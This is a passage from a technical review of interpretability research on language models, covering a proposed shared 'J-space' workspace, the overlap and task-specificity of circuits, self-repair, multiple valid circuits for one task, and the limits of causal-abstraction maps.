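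A list of concepts also leaves out how they fit together. For example, a list of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show which is the animal and which is the answer. In the studies of deduction, models used labels for a word's role or order of appearance. The lens can only show concepts that have a single-word name, which these labels may lack. The researchers acknowledge that the model may impose such structure on the J-space and that their method wouldn't detect it.

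### One shared store or separate mechanisms

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses to the paper from outside researchers whom Anthropic invited to comment. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They also point out that the J-space has no dedicated neurons and lacks the feedback loops that sustain activity in the brain.

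Their theory predicts that information enters the workspace all at once or not at all. They asked for a test of this while the paper was in progress, and Gurnee and colleagues added an experiment that blended the input vectors for two countries. In early layers, the activation varied smoothly with the blend, but from about layer 38 it was usually close to the activation for one country or the other. The main measurement didn't use the lens, so it is independent evidence that something changes at that depth.

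Dehaene and Naccache also proposed a test of memory across a gap. The model sees sequences in which, for example, "river" comes last whenever "violin" comes first. In their preliminary results, ablating the J-space impaired the model's prediction of the last word at longer gaps, but not when the two words were adjacent. If these results are confirmed, they would connect the J-space to keeping information available for later use, a more basic ability than multi-step reasoning.

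Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, are more cautious about whether the J-space is a single mechanism. They separate three claims:

1. Some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
2. These representations form a unified stream, with common mechanisms that control what enters it and how it affects the rest of the model.
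3. The stream has the full structure that global workspace theory describes, including specialised modules that all receive its contents.

Butlin and colleagues find strong support for the first claim but consider the evidence for the second inconclusive. Part of their objection is that the lens picks out directions that strongly affect future words, so it's less surprising that these directions also have large effects inside the model. Some directions might help with arithmetic and others with creative writing, through unrelated mechanisms. The attention heads that copy J-space content are evidence of a common mechanism, but their scores are averages, so each head might copy only some of the concepts.

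If only the first claim is true, the lens reveals a format that many computations share, but researchers would still have to explain each computation separately to explain general reasoning. The country swaps support a shared format. They don't show that the model uses one procedure to look up capitals, currencies and authors, and the paper's findings could all hold without one.

### Corrections to the lens and tests on open models

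Some of the failures may come from the lens rather than the model. The standard version has vectors only for single tokens, so it shows "blackmail" as the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues built a version for longer words, using the model's average activation in passages that lead up to each word. With it, they swapped "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" in a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, and the answer changed from "Russian" to "German". But this version sometimes skips to the answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does.

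Other changes improve the average itself. The R-lens replaces ordinary gradients with layerwise relevance propagation, another way of assigning credit backwards through a network. This is meant to make the lens more reliable in early layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, combine this with further changes in the J++ lens. They found that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average. So the J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard groups that give poor readings. It also filters out irrelevant tokens that keep appearing.

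The corrected lens is still one matrix per layer, so researchers can repeat the earlier experiments with it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report, in work they call preliminary, that it shows intermediate concepts more reliably than either the original lens or the R-lens. The correction is relevant to the apparent start of the J-space at layer 38, because Gurnee and colleagues couldn't tell whether earlier layers lack such content or their lens fails to read it. The correction alone would not explain how the model gets from one concept to the next.

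Outside researchers can't inspect Claude's activations, so independent checks depend on open models. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on one such model for the external commentary. Anthropic has released code for the original lens, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey have released theirs, with a demonstration on Neuronpedia. Others can use this code to test whether the swaps work equally well for concepts and questions that Anthropic didn't choose.

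## Do different tasks use different circuits?

The J-space experiments suggest that several tasks can use the same representation. To learn whether those tasks also share the components that process it, researchers have to find each task's circuit in the same model, with the same method, and compare the circuits.

### Overlap and chance

Researchers usually measure the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of components in both by the number in at least one, as de Varda and colleagues did for sums in digits and words. Some overlap arises by chance. If two circuits each contain 100 of a model's 1,000 components, each component of the first has a one-in-ten chance of belonging to the second, so they share 10 on average, an overlap of 10/190, or about 0.05. If they shared 40, the overlap would be 40/160 = 0.25, well above chance. But if each circuit contained half the model, chance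 alone would give 250/750 = 0.33. An overlap score is therefore hard to interpret without the sizes of the circuits.

*Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing* (2024) compares the circuits for different tasks. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's parameters, so a random selection of the same size would cover about 5% of any circuit. The real circuits shared between 13% and 18% of their parameters.

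Differences in size also limit the overlap score. A circuit of 10 components that lies entirely inside a circuit of 100 scores only 0.1, so some researchers also report the fraction of one circuit that the other contains. The calculation of chance overlap assumes that every component is equally likely to enter a circuit, but circuit-finding methods often favour MLP layers over attention heads.

### Early evidence of reuse

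*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) made one of the first comparisons, between the name circuit in GPT-2 and a circuit for questions about coloured objects. In the coloured-objects task, the model is given a list of items, such as an orange textbook and a red puzzle, and must name the colour of one of them. The two circuits share 78% of their attention heads in GPT-2 Medium, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026).

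The result did not fully hold in larger versions of GPT-2. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the strongest direct effect on the answer in each task. In GPT-2 Large, the two tasks shared five of these heads, compared with far less than one expected by chance. In GPT-2 XL, they shared none. Even there, heads that copy the answer seemed to contribute to both tasks, so GPT-2 XL may use different heads for each task to perform the same kind of operation. The researchers called this analysis preliminary and warned that it is very difficult to quantify exactly how similar two circuits are.

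A high overlap also doesn't guarantee that one circuit can perform the other's task. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, found circuits for operations on strings of symbols. Most pairs of circuits overlapped by 0.20 to 0.30, while the circuits for three similar operations (reversing, swapping and shifting) overlapped with one another by 0.36 to 0.42. Yet these three circuits did worse on other tasks than the remaining circuits did.

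Rai and colleagues tested circuits on variants of the name task and showed that they often transfer in only one direction. They also found the same weak link between overlap and function when they compared 136 pairs of variants across four tasks. Pairs whose circuits worked on each other's prompts had a median overlap of 0.54, compared with 0.55 for pairs where only one circuit worked on the other's prompts and 0.45 for pairs where neither did. Running one circuit on another task is therefore a more informative test than counting shared parts.

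### Consistent within a task, but not specific to it

Two tasks that share components may share a method, or they may both depend on parts that the model needs for everything. Li and Subramani set out to distinguish these possibilities in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with up to 4 billion parameters. They studied two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the name task, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and two sets of science exam questions, ARC Easy and the harder ARC Challenge.

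For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers scored every attention head and MLP layer and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept on at least half of its prompts. They did the same for individual MLP neurons. To check that the results didn't depend on one scoring method, they used two fast approximations of activation patching. EAP-IG estimates a component's effect from gradients at several points between the original and altered prompts, and RelP uses layerwise relevance propagation instead of ordinary gradients.

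A circuit is consistent if it covers most of what the method finds on each separate prompt. It is specific if removing it harms its own task more than removing another task's circuit does:

specificity gap = accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by ablating the other tasks' circuits

Suppose that ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 percentage points, and that ablating the other five circuits lowers it by 58 on average. The gap is 2 points, so there is little reason to call the first circuit an addition circuit. The average results were as follows:

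| Units and scoring method | Median consistency | Specificity gap, setting activations to zero | Specificity gap, setting them to an average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| MLP neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

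Circuits made of whole components recur across prompts but are barely specific to their task. Circuits made of neurons are much more task-specific, but only a small fraction of their neurons recur. The 5.4-point gap for RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it is about 13 points in each. In the other three models, it is between −1.0 and 1.1 points.

Changing the scoring method altered the circuits more than changing the task did. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

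### How much the MLP layers explain

Most of the shared components are MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, and 14 of these were MLP layers. One of the three shared attention heads mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, a common way for a head to do very little. Another attends to the tokens that matter for the task, with 34% of its attention on the digits in addition and 47% on the names in the name task. Li and Subramani interpret the shared components as general-purpose machinery.

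A simple calculation of chance overlap can be misleading when circuits are large. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit consists of 24 of the model's 26 MLP layers and no attention heads. Any other circuit of 24 MLP layers would have to share at least 22 of them. The high overlaps in the Gemma models, from 0.62 to 1.00, are therefore evidence of little beyond the method's tendency to select MLP layers. The size of these circuits also complicates the test of whether a circuit matters at all, which compares it with a random set that has the same number of heads and MLP layers. When a circuit contains nearly every MLP layer, too few remain outside it to form such a set.

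The overlap in Llama-3.2-3B is better evidence of reuse. Its addition circuit has 57 of the model's 700 components and shares an average of 26 of them with another task's circuit, whereas a random selection would share about 5. But the addition circuit includes all 28 MLP layers, so it automatically shares every MLP layer in the other circuits, about 18 on average. The other 8 or so shared components are attention heads, compared with about 2 expected by chance. So the model does reuse heads, but most of the overlap comes from MLP layers.

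Two tasks using the same MLP layer is also weak evidence that they share a computation. An MLP layer in Gemma 2 2B contains 9,216 neurons, and the two tasks could use entirely different ones. This would explain why the overlap between neuron circuits for different tasks is near zero, except between the two sets of science questions.

Most circuits were not specific to their tasks, and addition was the main exception. For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani separated the components shared by both circuits from those found in only one. They used a stricter version of each circuit, which included only components selected on every prompt. Ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% of its accuracy on other tasks. For the remaining tasks, ablating the shared components did the most damage, and ablating the components found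 in only one circuit harmed other tasks about as much as that circuit's own task.

A model can have a consistent circuit for a task it hasn't mastered. In OLMo-2-1B, circuits were most consistent early in training, when the model's accuracy on addition and on the multiple-choice questions was still close to chance.

### Names and sums against science questions

Li and Subramani took the name task, the colour questions and the science questions from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a common set of tests that Mueller and colleagues published in 2025. Comparing these tasks should indicate whether circuits describe a fixed template better than they do varied questions. With whole components, consistency in Gemma 2 2B was between 91% and 100% on every task, so there was no such contrast.

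A contrast appears with features. In the same model, Li and Subramani built circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders and measured how much of each prompt's circuit the common features covered:

| Task | Consistency of feature circuits |
|---|---|
| Addition | 41% |
| Questions about colours | 29% |
| Choosing the right name | 22% |
| Boolean logic and both sets of science questions | 2–5% |

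Science questions vary more than sums, so it makes sense that fewer features recur across them. Variety doesn't explain the low score for Boolean logic, which also has a fixed format. But the model's accuracy on Boolean logic was close to guessing, so the low score may only mean that the model had no reliable method. Addition's score also depends on whether the test uses features or neurons. With neurons, it was only 4%.

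Even the features that recur across prompts may not determine the model's answer. When the researchers ablated the 256 features common to the name prompts, the model's accuracy stayed at 100%. When they instead ablated each prompt's own most important features, the probability of the right name fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts.

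The contrast pairs for the science questions also limit what we can learn about reasoning from a circuit. The altered prompt keeps the same question and answers but reorders the options, so the correct letter changes. Patching between these prompts would mainly find components that connect an answer to its letter, not those that work out the answer. Consistent with this, the RelP circuits for the colour and science questions overlap by 0.46 to 0.86, although the two subjects share only the multiple-choice format. A high score on such questions would not show that a circuit explains how the model reasons about science.

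### Grammar and reasoning

Imaging studies have found that the brain's language regions respond little to mathematics and logic, although some neuroscientists dispute the separation. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for a similar division in five language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

They chose five tasks about the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject or forming the plural of an invented word. Five other tasks involved using language to track a situation, recall a fact or reason. These included the name task, finding which object is in a box, naming a country's capital and choosing a year later than a given one. For each task, they ranked the connections between components and kept the fewest needed to reach 85% faithfulness. On average, the circuits contained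 between 0.7% and 3% of a model's connections.

They then compared the circuits by overlap and by cross-task faithfulness, which is how much of the model's behaviour on one task another task's circuit reproduces:

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks about form | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two tasks about use | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

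Nearly all of the overlaps were above chance, which would be about 0.01 for circuits with 2% of the connections each. But circuits for two grammatical tasks overlapped hardly more than circuits for a grammatical task and a factual one, so the overlaps don't reveal a grammar network. Cross-task faithfulness separated the two groups better, especially when Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis with whole components and with neurons. They conclude that grammatical tasks may share some mechanisms, even though no single region of the model handles them all.

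MLP layers again accounted for most of what the tasks shared. Every circuit included all of them, and the connections common to all the circuits were mostly between MLP layers, throughout the model. Excluding these connections at least halved the size of each circuit, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

*K-MSHC* (2025), which compares sets of attention heads in Gemma-9B, also found that tasks shared many heads of modest importance but very few of the most important ones. As the threshold for importance rose, the overlap between grammar and arithmetic fell faster than the overlap between the other pairs of tasks.

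The second row of the table is most relevant to general reasoning. A median of 0.14 means a circuit for one task about use typically reproduces only about a seventh of the model's behaviour on another. The pairs with higher overlap were mostly similar tasks. Naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to had an overlap of 0.43. The name task, the coloured objects and the boxes, which all require the model to keep track of things in the prompt, had an average overlap of 0.27. In Llama-3 8B, however, arithmetic and choosing a later year had no especially high overlap, although both involve numbers. The tasks are all narrow, so these results can't rule out common mechanisms in longer reasoning.

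### Recall and reasoning

A more direct attempt to isolate reasoning comes from Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 30 questions that call for a remembered fact and 30 that call for inference. Some of the second kind were puzzles in which the model had to work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences. The researchers identified layers, heads and neurons that were more active on one kind of question, then disabled them:

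| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Those linked to recall | −15% | −2% |
| Those linked to reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| A random set of the same size | −2% | −2% |

We would expect this pattern if the model used partly separate components for the two abilities. However, with 30 questions of each kind, a drop of 15 percentage points is four or five answers. The questions also differ in ways unrelated to reasoning. A puzzle with a list of translations looks very different from a request for the capital of France, and a component that responds to the puzzle's format would count as specialised for reasoning. A model could also answer one of the simpler reasoning questions from memory. It asks which continent Paris is in, given that Paris is the capital of France and France is in Europe.

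Fartale and colleagues also claim that early layers support recall and later ones support reasoning. But in their list of consistently specialised layers, the reasoning layers are 1, 2 and 18, while the recall layers range from 3 to 25. They say the pattern holds across three families of models, but report using only one model for all their analysis. The study is a useful first test of selective damage, but it is too small and inconsistent to establish a separate reasoning circuit.

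### One circuit for two unrelated tasks

If we searched for a single circuit across many kinds of reasoning problems, a good faithfulness score would prove little, as Rai and colleagues show. They took pairs of tasks whose circuits worked poorly on each other's prompts, mixed the prompts in equal numbers, and searched for one circuit for the mixture.

In one mixture, half the prompts were sums such as "10 + 50 =". The other half listed objects in boxes and asked what one of the boxes contained. The circuits each had 5% of the connections in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On the scale below, 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than ablating everything:

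| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on sums | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit was no larger than either specialised circuit and did at least as well as each on that circuit's own task. It did not use a common method for both tasks. Of its connections, 28% were in both specialised circuits, 15% were only in the sums circuit, 55% were only in the boxes circuit, and 2% were in neither.

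This happens because the search averages each connection's score over all the prompts. Suppose one connection scores 10 on sums and 0 on boxes, and another scores the reverse. Both average 5, so both rank above a connection that scores 1 on everything. The model has roughly a million connections, so a circuit with 5% of them contains about 50,000, which is evidently enough for two mechanisms. The mixture can also be uneven. In GPT-2, a circuit found on a mixture with only 30% name prompts was 88% as faithful as a dedicated name circuit.

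Rai and colleagues found the effect in all ten combinations of model and task pair that they tested with EAP-IG, but in only seven of nine with a cruder scoring method. In one exception, the circuit for sums and boxes scored 0.71 on sums and only 0.08 on boxes, so the search had in effect found a circuit for just one task. In the other, the specialised circuits already worked to some extent on each other's prompts, so there was little to mix.

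A circuit for "reasoning in general" could therefore be highly faithful and still be a collection of unrelated mechanisms. If models reason with many specialised mechanisms, that collection might even be an accurate list of the parts involved. But it would not be evidence that one procedure handles all the problems, or predict what the model does with a new kind of problem. To do either, the circuit would have to work on types of problems that were not used to find it. Hanna and colleagues found low cross-task scores, which suggests that this would be hard, at least for circuits as small as theirs.

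Rai and colleagues propose scoring the connections separately for each prompt, grouping prompts with similar scores and then finding a circuit for each group. On mixtures of different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task, although the method used no task labels. Within a single task, it also separated the seven pairs of variants in which neither variant's circuit worked on the other. When at least one circuit did work on the other variant, however, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. The method is therefore much less reliable at separating mechanisms within a task than at separating tasks.

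## Why narrow tasks yield clearer explanations

Researchers can explain how a model adds two numbers much better than how it works through an open-ended problem. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. There are six main explanations for why the gap is smaller on narrow tasks. Some concern the methods, others concern the models, and one is that part of the difference comes from how researchers choose what to study.

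### Contrast pairs and single answer tokens

Activation patching requires a pair of contrasting prompts and a number that summarises the answer, usually a logit difference. Open-ended reasoning seldom provides either. Two correct proofs of a theorem may not share a sentence, so no pair of tokens separates right from wrong. Changing one premise can also alter everything the model writes afterwards, so the two runs no longer match position by position.

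If fitting tasks into the required format were the main obstacle, explanations should be clear whenever researchers manage to do it. Researchers do act as if the format matters. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared circuits in two families of models using 493 newly collected facts, because existing question sets contain answers of several tokens and questions that chain facts together, both of which complicate the ablation of single heads. For the name task, the study kept only names that are one token long. The researchers who studied web agents and stories about beliefs also struggled to construct good contrast pairs.

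A contrast pair and a short answer don't guarantee a clear result. Multiple-choice science questions have both, but their feature circuits in Gemma 2 2B were far less consistent than those for addition. Those pairs only reordered the options, so pairs that isolate a step of the reasoning might give clearer results. The deduction studies used such pairs, but they explained how a model finds the right rule better than how it applies that rule.

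### Self-repair and parallel paths

Ablation is easiest to interpret when the rest of the model works as before, but often it doesn't. In self-repair, later components change their output to compensate for an ablated one, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues called this the hydra effect.

measured effect = direct contribution − compensation

Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference, and other components compensate for 70% of that contribution when the head is ablated, as in McGrath and colleagues' results. Ablating the head then lowers the logit difference by only 0.6, so a researcher who keeps only components with an effect above 1 would discard it.

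Parallel paths cause a similar problem even without compensation. If two routes to the answer are both active in an ordinary run and either is enough, removing one changes nothing. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, give an example from the name task in GPT-2. They studied the connections from the input to the first MLP layer, from that layer to an attention head in the eleventh layer, and from that head to the output. Removing any one of these three connections from the otherwise intact model lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Removing any two lowered it to about 31%, so the model usually scored the wrong name higher.

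Testing connections one at a time would have missed all three. The result is also puzzling, because the three connections form a single chain, and cutting any one of them is enough to break it.

Researchers can ablate components in combination to look for effects that single ablations miss, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The 700 components of Llama-3.2-3B form 244,650 pairs and about 57 million triples. If general reasoning uses more alternative routes than a narrow task does, single ablations will miss more of it.

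Self-repair makes ablation scores too low on any task, so it explains the difference between narrow and general tasks only if reasoning involves more of it. That condition is the explanation's weak point. The best-documented cases of self-repair come from the name task, which researchers still managed to explain fairly well, helped by path patching, which prevents other components from compensating. To find out whether reasoning involves more self-repair, researchers would have to compare single and joint ablations on narrow and general tasks in the same model.

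### Larger models and different architectures

Many of the clearest circuits were found in small models, while general reasoning requires large ones. Larger models have more components and may spread a computation over more of them. In an early test in 2023, Lieberum and colleagues applied circuit analysis to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. Venkatesh calls the evidence mixed because the standard techniques still located components at that size, but the researchers only partly understood what those components represent.

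Venkatesh argues that the design of the attention layers matters more than the number of parameters. The Pythia models use standard multi-head attention, in which every head computes its own queries, keys and values. The Qwen2.5 models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Venkatesh ablated heads one after another, starting with the most important, until performance had fallen by 80%. The table gives the number of ablations this took, from the smallest model to the largest:

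| Task | Pythia (160M, 1.4B, 6.9B) | Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Continuing a repeated random sequence | Over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Recalling facts that the whole family knows | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

If size alone made circuits more diffuse, the numbers would rise steadily within each family. They do so only for repeated sequences, and there the smallest Pythia model couldn't do the task in the first place. The difference between the families is much larger. (For facts, the paper's text also gives a figure of eight for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which conflicts with its results table.)

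It's less clear that Venkatesh found a concentrated circuit in Qwen2.5. Ablating one shared set of keys and values affects all six or seven heads that use it, so an ablation in Qwen2.5 can be a bigger intervention than one in Pythia. That can't explain a ratio of 50 to 1, but the location of the most damaging heads might. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, those heads are in the first layer for both names and facts. When two unrelated tasks both fail after first-layer ablations, the most likely reason is that much of the model depends on the ablated heads. Ablating a random middle-layer head did no harm, but a better control would check whether ablating the first-layer head also ruins unrelated tasks.

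Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. Only matched models, trained with and without shared keys and values, could isolate the effect of the architecture.

Harder tasks don't necessarily produce more diffuse activity, either. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the squared activation in a model's last hidden state lies in its largest 10% of coordinates. For an activation of (3, 1, 1, 1), for example, the largest quarter of the coordinates holds 9/12, or 75%, of the squared activation. The concentration rose with the difficulty of mathematics problems, and also when the researchers added wrong options, contradictory information or more text. This trend appeared across whole datasets and mainly in the last layer. It counts against a simple link between difficulty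 and diffuseness, but it doesn't show that the model uses fewer components on harder tasks, because many components can write to the same few coordinates.

Model size can't be the whole explanation, because the contrast between addition and science questions appeared within a single model. But size is hard to rule out as a partial cause, because models small enough to analyze completely can't do much general reasoning.

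### Several circuits for one task

A clear explanation may also be only one of many that pass the same tests. In a tiny network, researchers can count these explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as "either input, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

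Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly in isolation. They found an average of about 536 consistent ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, which gives more than 45,000 explanations for a very simple task. When they started from two candidate algorithms and searched for matching neurons, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

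In further networks, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. It fell as networks learned more logic gates at once, up to about four. This second trend suggests that a broader range of behaviour leaves fewer rival explanations, which makes it harder to use non-uniqueness to explain why general reasoning is harder to interpret. However, the networks learned at most six logic gates, a far narrower task than general reasoning.

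XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so a perfect score is easy to reach. Chen and colleagues found the same problem in a real language model. They required each circuit for the name task to work alone, with every other connection in GPT-2 set to zero, and penalised their search for reusing connections it had already found. This produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both gave the right name every time, but they shared only 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, though it is roughly twice the 46 or so connections that two random circuits of these sizes would share. After 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

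These circuits only had to give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, which a crude rule can achieve. A circuit that lowered a name's logit each time it appeared would rank "Mary" above "John", because "John" appears twice. The chain of three connections described earlier scored 86.7% on its own.

The circuits a search finds vary less under a stricter criterion. Chen and colleagues also ran another search method repeatedly under each of two goals, getting the right answer and matching GPT-2's full output distribution. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 0.06 with the first goal and 0.34 with the second. Part of the non-uniqueness therefore comes from using a weak criterion, but circuits with an overlap of 0.34 still differ substantially.

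The search itself may be responsible for some of the rest. It is a form of training, since it adjusts tens of thousands of on–off choices to get a high score, so it could assemble a circuit that the intact model never uses as a unit. Chen and colleagues maintain that the alternative circuits are present and active in normal operation, but connections can all be active without working together as they do in isolation.

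Méloux and colleagues point out that multiple explanations may not be a problem if they all predict the model's behaviour and help people control it. When their predictions differ, researchers can test them on new inputs to find out which are wrong.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

Causal abstraction seems to offer a stricter standard, because it tests a proposed algorithm by intervening on the model. To apply it, researchers train an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites an activation in new coordinates, and reserve some of those coordinates for each variable in the algorithm. They then test the match as follows:

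1. Run the model on two prompts and convert both activations into the new coordinates.
2. Replace the coordinates reserved for one variable in the first prompt with those from the second.
3. Convert the result back, let the model finish, and compare its answer with the one the algorithm gives after the same change.

The share of answers that match is called interchange intervention accuracy. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any invertible function, any network that solves a task can score perfectly against any algorithm that solves the same task. The two most important of the theorem's five assumptions are that each layer keeps enough information to identify the prompt and that, for every possible answer, some activation at that layer produces it.

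Under those conditions, the map can work like a lookup table. It identifies the prompts from the mixed coordinates, finds what the algorithm would answer, and returns an activation that makes the network give that answer. The network then contributes little beyond recognising the prompts and producing the output. (The other assumptions are that the possible inputs can be listed, that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that it solves the task.)

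In practice, even the last assumption was unnecessary. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models on the name task, with an algorithm whose single variable records the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, they got a perfect score on randomly initialised models, which can't do the task. Linear maps gave more sensible scores, which for the 410-million-parameter model rose as it learned the task and came close to perfect only once it was fully trained.

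An unrestricted map can also hide where a network represents an algorithm's variables. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, linear maps matched these variables much better in the first two layers than in the third, but the non-linear map matched them almost perfectly in all three.

The usual reply is to restrict which mappings count. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) connect the problem to an older philosophical debate. Early accounts held that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping links its states to the computation's states. Critics answered that such mappings are so easy to find that the claim becomes trivial. Geiger and colleagues argue that loose restrictions allow too many claims about what a system represents, and that such questions are best studied in connection with generalisation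 and prediction.

An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. When they tested a map on names it had not seen in training, it scored low, as a lookup table with no entries for those names would. The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that a map learned from limited data will work on new inputs. Testing on new inputs can therefore reject bad maps without deciding in advance how simple a good one must be.

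Requiring the map to be linear is a less reliable safeguard. Some representations may not be linear, and *Parasite Features* (2026) found that some linear maps connect causally unrelated features and so imitate a variable. In one task, such a map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations, a more restricted kind of linear map, failed to recover meaningful representations on tasks that needed more flexibility.

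Narrow tasks yield clearer explanations partly because researchers know the rule for the task. The rule involves a few variables, such as the order of two names, so researchers can look for each one with a simple map. Nobody has a comparable list of variables for general reasoning. Researchers may need more flexible maps to find anything, and a good score with a flexible map is weaker evidence than the same score with a simple one.

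### Many partial rules instead of one mechanism

All these difficulties could arise even if a model had a single general method of reasoning, and it may not have one. Training rewards anything that improves predictions, so a model can accumulate many rules that each work on some inputs, as general models seem to do in arithmetic. A study that uses one template might then involve only a few of these rules and produce a simple explanation. Each new subject or wording would involve other rules, which the explanation would also have to cover.

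Some evidence does suggest that reasoning depends on its subject. Circuits for one task about using language usually reproduce little of the model's behaviour on another, and swapping concepts in the J-space worked far better for countries than for number words. Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, looked for differences between subjects in more than 25,000 chains of thought by two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. One measure was the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the final-layer activations:

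| Subject | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 501 | 274 |
| Science | 237 | 235 |
| Mathematics | 501 | 501 |

In a fourth subject, programming, the larger model's activations fell into more distinct clusters. Anderson concludes that scale reorganises reasoning differently in each subject, but the two models come from different releases, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, so size isn't the only difference. The value 501 appears three times, which may indicate a ceiling in the measurement. Even a real change in the shape of the activations would not show that the model uses different operations for law and science.

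Anderson also reports that the activations zigzag in all subjects and both model sizes, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.4 between consecutive steps. This pattern need not reflect a shared mechanism, because a sequence of unrelated activations would give a similar result. Each step is the difference between two successive activations, so neighbouring steps contain the same middle activation with opposite signs. If the activations were independent, the average similarity would be about −0.5.

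The better evidence for shared operations comes from interventions. Language models can mark a word's role, match that role and retrieve the word, largely independently of the word's content, and Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same addition features in sums and journal references. These findings are compatible with partial rules, since a model could have general operations for copying, matching and retrieving but many specific rules for when to use them and what to do with the result. This combination currently fits the evidence better than either a single reasoning mechanism or a separate mechanism for every subject.

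Failing to find a general mechanism is weak evidence that none exists. Self-repair or a lack of contrast pairs could hide one. A search that can return many different circuits for one task could also easily return different circuits for two tasks that share a mechanism.

### Tasks chosen because they were tractable

The tasks that researchers have compared don't fairly represent either narrow or general tasks. Researchers chose the name task and its successors partly because they thought they could explain them, and later studies kept using the same ones. Chen and colleagues call the name task the most widely used in their field, and report their main results on GPT-2 because it is the only model that all the earlier search methods support. Researchers also tend to keep only the prompts a model answers correctly, which removes many of the cases where the model's method fails.

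If selection matters, explanations of narrow tasks should do worse on tests that other researchers designed. Several have, including the name circuit, which fails to reproduce most of the model's errors. When failures go unreported, published results also overstate how often explanations succeed. Lindsey and colleagues estimated a success rate for their attribution graphs, but few other studies do this.

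Selection can't account for everything. Some narrow tasks really do have clear explanations. For example, the formula for addition modulo 113 holds even on pairs of numbers that weren't in the network's training data. Selection also doesn't explain why those tasks were tractable, so at least one of the other reasons must also apply.

### Separating the explanations

Most of the six reasons can be true together. Partial rules and selection fit together particularly well, because a researcher who picks a convenient template also picks the few rules it involves. That would explain why an account can look complete at first and then fail on new wording. Self-repair and the lack of contrast pairs could both make the model harder to interpret, whatever mechanism it uses.

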